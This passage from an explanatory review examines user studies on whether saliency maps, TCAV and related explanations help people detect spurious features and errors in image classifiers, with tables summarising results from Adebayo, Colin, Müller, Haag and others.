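TCAV tests whether a network's output depends on a concept such as "hospital tag". The user chooses the concept and supplies example images of it. The method then finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that corresponds to the concept. For each image in a class, it calculates whether a small step in that direction would raise the network's score for that class. The TCAV score is the share of images for which the class score would rise. A TCAV score near 1 for the tag and the class "beagle" would suggest that tags raise the network's score for "beagle", but users only learn this if they think to test for tags.

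The table shows the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| What people saw | Normal model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV results | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation worked for people who had not been warned, because none led them to clearly reject the faulty model. Among these people, however, the median rating for the faulty model was 3 with saliency maps and 4 without, a statistically significant difference, while the median for the normal model was 4 in both groups. The maps seem to have made people somewhat more cautious about the faulty model, but not enough to reject it.

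The warning didn't lower the median rating for the faulty model among people who saw maps. It made a visible difference only with TCAV, where the median fell from 3 to 2. But medians on a five-point scale are coarse. Among people who were warned but saw only predictions, the median was higher for the faulty model than for the normal one, which suggests that some of these differences are due to chance.

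Knowing about the feature should still help in practice, because the developer then knows which images to inspect. A map can highlight a hospital tag only if the image has one. A developer who suspects the tag can collect tagged X-rays and look at the maps for the class that the tag predicts. Otherwise, the developer might look through dozens of untagged X-rays and find nothing suspicious. SmoothGrad maps for untagged X-rays did differ between the faulty and normal networks, with similarities of only 0.33 to 0.41, but a developer with one network has no normal map for comparison.

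Automatic methods can suggest features nobody has thought of, but they may miss the important one. Adebayo and colleagues tried dividing images into segments, as one such method does to find candidate concepts. The segmentation software separated the hospital tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of the examples, and failed to isolate the stripes or the blur.

Once someone suspects that a model relies on a tag in its images, editing the images, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with their horse pictures, is a better test than looking at more saliency maps.

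### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin and colleagues found a much larger benefit for people who had received no warning. They compared six kinds of saliency map in three tasks, only the first of which had a known spurious feature:

- In the first task, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The researchers had chosen the training photographs to produce this bias.
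- In the second, a classifier distinguished two plant families by their leaves. The researchers chose families that can't be told apart by the shape of the leaf, so people had to discover subtler differences in the veins or edges.
- In the third, a standard network often confused two species of fox, the kit fox and the red fox.

Each task had about 240 participants, with about 30 in each group. People studied five images with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. In the tasks with animals, the classifier was wrong on half the images, so someone who always expected it to be right would have scored 50%.

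The table shows forecast accuracy averaged over the three rounds. Asterisks mark scores significantly better than those of people without maps. "Occlusion" covers one part of the image at a time and records how the model's score changes.

| Maps seen during study | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5%* | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9%* | 82.6% | 55.4% |
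| SmoothGrad | 74.0%* | 85.0%* | 55.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4%* | 58.7% |
| Gradient multiplied by pixel value | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Plain gradient | 65.6% | 84.8%* | 60.0% |

In the husky task, people with Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted about four more of the 21 test images than people without maps. In the leaf task, people with the best maps correctly predicted about two more. Differences between the groups accounted for about 9% of the variation in individual scores in the husky task, which the researchers call a medium effect, and about 4% in the leaf task, which they call a small one. In the fox task, the groups did not differ significantly, and scores were lower with five of the six kinds of map than with no map.

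No kind of map was best in every task. Grad-CAM was clearly the best when the decisive feature was a large area of background. Plain gradient maps helped little there but were among the best for leaves. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM's blurry highlights are enough to show snow, while finer maps can show veins and leaf edges.

Colin and colleagues suggest that maps failed for foxes because a map shows where an important feature is but not what it is. They tested this by measuring how alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The maps helped less when the regions were more alike, and the fox regions were very similar for every kind of map. Snow and grass, by contrast, look different, so a highlight on either is easy to interpret.

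This explanation is plausible but is based on only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. The fox classifier's mistakes may have had no simple cause that people could learn from 15 examples. However, the result fits the findings of Shen and Huang and of the HIVE researchers that people performed poorly when they used maps to understand ordinary errors.

Several differences could explain why maps helped more with huskies than with the faulty models that Adebayo and colleagues tested. Every photograph of a husky or wolf has a background, so people could see the decisive feature in whichever images they looked at. They also saw examples in which the classifier mislabeled the animal, which gave them a reason to look for another rule. And they only had to predict the label, which they could do by learning that snow means "wolf", without deciding whether a classifier that relies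 on snow is fit for use.

### How developers search for faults

Developers usually have to decide for themselves which images to examine and when to stop. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, studied this process with 18 machine-learning practitioners. They built a tool for investigating a classifier of bird species, which offered:

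- accuracy figures for each species
- saliency maps for single photographs
- summaries in words of the features the classifier used across many photographs
- comparisons between photographs or species
- questions about what the classifier would do if a feature were absent

The researchers focused mainly on wrong predictions, unsuitable features and problems in the training data. About 12 of the 18 practitioners identified faults, usually by combining several kinds of explanation. The study had no group without the tool, so we can't tell how many would have found faults anyway or how much the saliency maps contributed.

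To explain the tool, Balayn and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises the gila woodpecker by the cactus it is standing on. A saliency map can suggest this from one photograph, but the developer then needs to know how often it happens. The practitioners they interviewed beforehand usually formed an idea from a single image and checked it on others. Some wanted the tool to report the frequency, for example that the classifier had used a cactus in 80% of the photographs it labelled "gila woodpecker".

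In the same example, the reasoning error described in the section on naming features could mislead a developer. Suppose the classifier is right in 90% of the cases where it uses the cactus, but only 20% of the cases where it uses the bird's breast and belly. Someone who judged each feature's relevance by whether the prediction was right would wrongly conclude that the classifier doesn't use the bird's body. A developer who examines only wrong predictions might also overlook the cactus, because predictions based on it are usually right. The fault would become obvious only with images of a woodpecker on a fence or another bird on a cactus.

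Saliency maps can help developers avoid this last mistake. According to Müller, practitioners in the study by Balayn and colleagues used them to recognise that a classifier could be faulty even when its predictions were right. But some stopped searching once they had found an apparent problem in a few examples. Balayn and colleagues attribute some wrong diagnoses to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. A developer who notices the cactus first might blame it for every mistake and never discover that the classifier also confuses two species with similar wings.

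Müller also summarises research by Sun and colleagues (2023), in which professional developers described how they work with saliency maps. They used maps to form and test ideas about which features a model relied on, to notice when it focused on an unreasonable area, and to find out why it failed on new kinds of image. But this took a lot of effort. Developers who picked out a few striking images often couldn't tell whether the problem affected the whole collection, and even when it did, they didn't always know how to fix it. These accounts show how developers find maps useful, but they don't measure whether developers find more faults with maps than without them.

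### Marking concepts as spurious

Some newer methods let people judge a model's features from a list, so they don't have to guess which features to test. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), graduate students in computer science marked which of a model's learned concepts they considered spurious. They did this for two kinds of model and two image collections, including Waterbirds. Researchers made Waterbirds by pasting birds onto land or water backgrounds, so the background is a known spurious feature.

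Marking spurious concepts is easier than finding an unknown tag with saliency maps. If a concept shows patches of water, a student who knows that the model should identify birds can mark it without having suspected water beforehand. But this works only if the spurious feature appears as a separate, recognisable concept. A concept that combines a duck's feet with the surrounding water would be hard to judge. The study involved only six sessions, too few to establish how reliably people can mark spurious concepts.

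People may also find a feature but misunderstand it. In the 2026 curve experiment by Baer and colleagues, most people did so even with an accurate heatmap. A tag or a patch of snow is easier to name than the shape of a curve, which may be why the clearest benefits in photographs come from easily named features.

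## What reviews of the experiments conclude

A single experiment usually covers one task and one or two models, so it can't show how the value of saliency maps varies between tasks. Reviews can compare many experiments. Müller collected 68 user studies from 52 publications. Each study measured what people did with saliency maps, not just how they rated them, and 47 compared the maps with a no-explanation baseline. The study counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

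| Result in at least one comparison | Studies | Share of the 47 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | 26 | 55.3% |
| No effect | 33 | 70.2% |
| Harm | 14 | 29.8% |

The shares add up to 155% because one study can appear in several rows. In Colin and colleagues' leaf task, for example, three kinds of map significantly improved forecasts and three did not, so the study counts as both a benefit and a null result.

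The counts also don't measure the size of the effects. Maps raised forecast accuracy by 5.6 points in the cat and horse experiment and by 20.9 points in the best group of the husky experiment, but each result counts as one benefit. A null result may only mean that a study was too small to detect a modest gain. Müller therefore warns against reading much into the percentages and looks for the conditions under which maps help.

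### Understanding which features matter

Müller sorted the studies by what people had to work out, because the same instruction can require different kinds of understanding. The evidence that saliency maps help was most consistent when people had to detect a model's biases. The results conflicted when people had to understand which image features affect a model's performance, even though the maps seem well suited to this task.

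The review's main text bases this conclusion on seven publications. Its appendix lists five more that used the same task and reported whether maps helped. The table compares the review's labels with the experiments described in earlier sections.

| Study | Label in the text | Label in the appendix | Does it fit the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classification** | | | |
| Alqaraawi and colleagues | Benefit | Benefit | Partly, the gain in forecasts was small |
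| Folke and colleagues | Depends on whether the model is right | Benefit and harm | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues (2021) | Left out | Benefit and harm | Yes |
| Yang, Folke and Shafto | Left out | Benefit and no effect | Yes |
| Sokol and Flach | Left out | Benefit | Preliminary evidence only |
| Kim and colleagues | Left out | Benefit and no effect | Only in comparison with guessing |
| **VQA** | | | |
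| Park and colleagues | Benefit | Benefit | Not for maps alone |
| Ray and colleagues (2021) | No effect | No effect | Yes |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues | Left out | No effect | Yes |
| Alipour and colleagues | Mixed | Benefit and no effect | Partly, the test pooled several kinds of explanation |
| Lerman and colleagues | Mixed | Benefit and no effect | No, Grad-CAM maps did no better than guessing |
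| Ray and colleagues (2019) | Mixed | One study with benefit and no effect, one with harm and no effect | Doubtful, both entries use the same games |

Müller summarizes the paper by Alqaraawi and colleagues as finding that maps helped people understand which features the model uses but not how those features affect its predictions. "Mixed" would fit that summary better than the more positive label in the review. The paper by Park and colleagues arguably doesn't belong in the review, because Müller's criteria exclude studies that tested maps only in combination with other explanations, and Park and colleagues never showed a map without text.

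The VQA results look better than they are because the text leaves out Chandrasekaran and colleagues. With their experiment included and the other labels corrected, none of the six VQA publications shows that plain maps help people with this task. The classification results are more favourable. The experiments by Alqaraawi and colleagues, by Folke and colleagues, and the two led by Yang all found gains, mainly on predictions the model got wrong.

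### Judging the model and judging the image

Müller's review mainly finds that when saliency maps help depends on whether people are judging the model or the image. If people are judging the model, by predicting its output, predicting whether it will be right, or looking for its biases, maps help mostly when the model's prediction is wrong. If they are classifying the image themselves, often with the model's help, maps help only when the prediction is right.

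A plausible reason for this difference is that people judging a model need to notice when it is doing something odd, while people looking for a tumour need to find the right spot, which a map can show only if the model has found it. Müller notes that earlier research on visual inspection, including mammography, found the same thing with simple highlights. They helped when the system was correct, but when it was wrong, people missed real targets or reported ones that weren't there.

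The review's main example of people judging the image is a 2019 experiment by Sayres and colleagues, in which medical experts graded retinal images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The experts had help from a model and Integrated Gradients heatmaps. Müller reports that the heatmaps helped only when the model was correct. They made diagnoses more accurate for patients with the disease but less accurate for patients without it, because the experts saw problems in healthy eyes.

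The harm to healthy patients may occur even when the model is right. If the model correctly identifies an eye as healthy, the heatmap may still highlight part of the retina, which a doctor may mistake for a lesion. Whether a heatmap helps may therefore depend on whether the eye has a lesion, as well as on whether the model is right.

Reviews also disagree about the overall result of this experiment. Müller reports that heatmaps made diagnosis faster but not more accurate. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that predictions with heatmaps led to more accurate grading than predictions alone or no help, and that grading was slower at first but became faster with experience. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* credits the improvement to predicted grades and heatmaps together. Müller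 notes that accuracy improved by a similar amount without heatmaps, so much of the gain may have come from the predictions.

Little evidence supports the claim that maps help people judge images only when the model is right. Müller cites five publications for it, but only the experiment by Sayres and colleagues seems to compare right and wrong predictions in a task where people judged images. In two of the others, by Colin and colleagues and by Fel and colleagues (2023), people predicted a classifier's output, and the review's appendix lists both as studies of judging the model. In the remaining two, by Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018) and by Wang and Vasconcelos (2023), people were taught with maps to distinguish similar categories, such as species of butterflies or birds. The appendix doesn't list the model's correctness as an influence on the results of either.

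The 2024 version of the review states the pattern in its abstract, but the abstract of Müller's 2025 journal article says only that the outcomes depended strongly on AI accuracy.

If people do better with saliency maps when the model's prediction is correct, that doesn't show they learned anything from the highlighted areas, because the maps may only have made them agree with the model more often.

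### Exceptions to the pattern

Saliency maps don't always help people judge a model's wrong predictions. They didn't help in the fox task of Colin and colleagues or in a similar task by Fel and colleagues, and they made people's judgments worse in Shen and Huang's experiments. Müller suggests that maps help with errors caused by spurious features but not with confusions between similar-looking classes. This fits the fox and husky results but not Shen and Huang's, where maps also made it harder to guess errors that came from the background.

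Saliency maps can also help people judge a model's correct predictions, as they did in the leaf task. Müller cites this result as support for the claim about judging images, but it is an exception to the claim that maps mostly help people judge a model when it is wrong.

A study by Cau and colleagues (2023), in which people classified images of digits, is hard to reconcile with either claim. Müller reports that saliency maps made people agree more with predictions the model was unsure about and less with those it was confident about. If the confident predictions were more often right, the maps made people doubt the predictions that were more likely to be correct.

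The distinction between judging a model and judging an image is also unclear. Müller describes two tasks with the same structure. In one, people decide whether part of an image matches a word, which the review counts as judging the image. In the other, they accept or reject a model's label for an image, which the review counts as judging the model. Whether people can already see the model's answer may matter more. In a study by Stock and Cisse (2018), participants could see the answer and maps made them agree more with wrong predictions, whereas maps caused doubt in the forecasting experiments.

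### The quality of the evidence

Only 52.9% of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. Müller included studies with small samples or no statistics to cover as many conditions as possible, and writes that the methods of most of the studies raise concerns. Müller doesn't combine the studies' results into an average effect.

At least 61.8% of the studies used laypeople, and another 16.2% didn't describe their participants, who were probably also laypeople. AI experts took part in only four studies (5.9%). The studies therefore provide little evidence about the developers who would use saliency maps to look for spurious features in their own models.

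In about half of the publications, the user study was an addition to a paper about a new technical method. This may bias comparisons between plain saliency maps and newer explanations. Plain maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared the two, but Müller points out that researchers often design these studies to show the advantages of their own method.

Müller also had to infer what each task required people to understand, and acknowledges that this is error-prone. Müller searched the literature in February 2024, so the review misses much of the recent work.

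### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Later reviews have not resolved the disagreement. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey that found that user studies often report inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance.

The best estimate of an average effect comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people made decisions with an AI system's help. AI predictions with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) compared with no help. Compared with predictions alone, explanations added only 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is a gain of 0.9 points.

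Even this small gain may be too high, because weaker studies reported larger effects.

| Risk of bias in the studies | Gain from explanations over predictions alone |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Explanations that show which features mattered, including saliency maps, had an average gain of 0.11. This was not significantly different from the gain for other kinds of explanation.

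Haag's results support Müller's conclusion that explanations rarely improve people's own decisions much. They don't show whether the benefit depends on the model being right, because Haag couldn't examine the effect of AI accuracy. The studies either didn't report the necessary measures or were too similar. Explanations could help when the model is right and hurt when it is wrong, and the average effect would still be near zero. Haag also included studies of text and tables, and excluded studies that asked people to predict a model's output. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence on whether saliency maps help people understand a model.

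*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The search ran until November 2025, and 23 of the studies date from that year. Most of the 51 studies tested heatmaps or similar explanations. Clinicians tended to rate these well, but in the more rigorous studies, heatmaps rarely improved diagnosis.

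Of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions, 23 reported a positive effect, but some of these effects came from the AI predictions rather than the explanations. In one study counted as positive, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans correctly 82.5% of the time without help, 87.7% with predictions and 88.5% with predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made to their decisions after seeing them were for the worse. In another study, 45 emergency physicians who received predictions with Grad-CAM maps during their normal work didn't change their diagnoses.

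Ud Din and colleagues find some support for Müller's claim about judging images. Six of the studies they reviewed had mixed results, often because explanations improved diagnoses when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong. However, they cite only two studies as evidence of this effect, and one had six clinicians and tested other kinds of explanation. They rated only eight studies in the whole review as having a low risk of bias, and the median study had ten clinicians.

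Some recent experiments have found clearer gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with predictions alone and 82.7% with predictions and explanations, a statistically significant difference. With explanations, 34 did better, but 20 did worse. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* reports a benefit in screening for the eye disease that Sayres and colleagues studied. Its model was designed to be interpretable, so the result may not apply to saliency maps computed afterwards for an ordinary network.

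Other new studies have the same weaknesses as older ones. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that Grad-CAM maps raised radiologists' accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9%. Only three radiologists took part, and they always read the scans without maps first, so some of the gain could come from seeing the same scans twice.

Some researchers still measure only how people rate the saliency maps, as Bhusal and colleagues did in 2026. Their training method lowered the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 66.6% on one collection of photographs, and the ratings don't show whether people would have noticed the additional errors.
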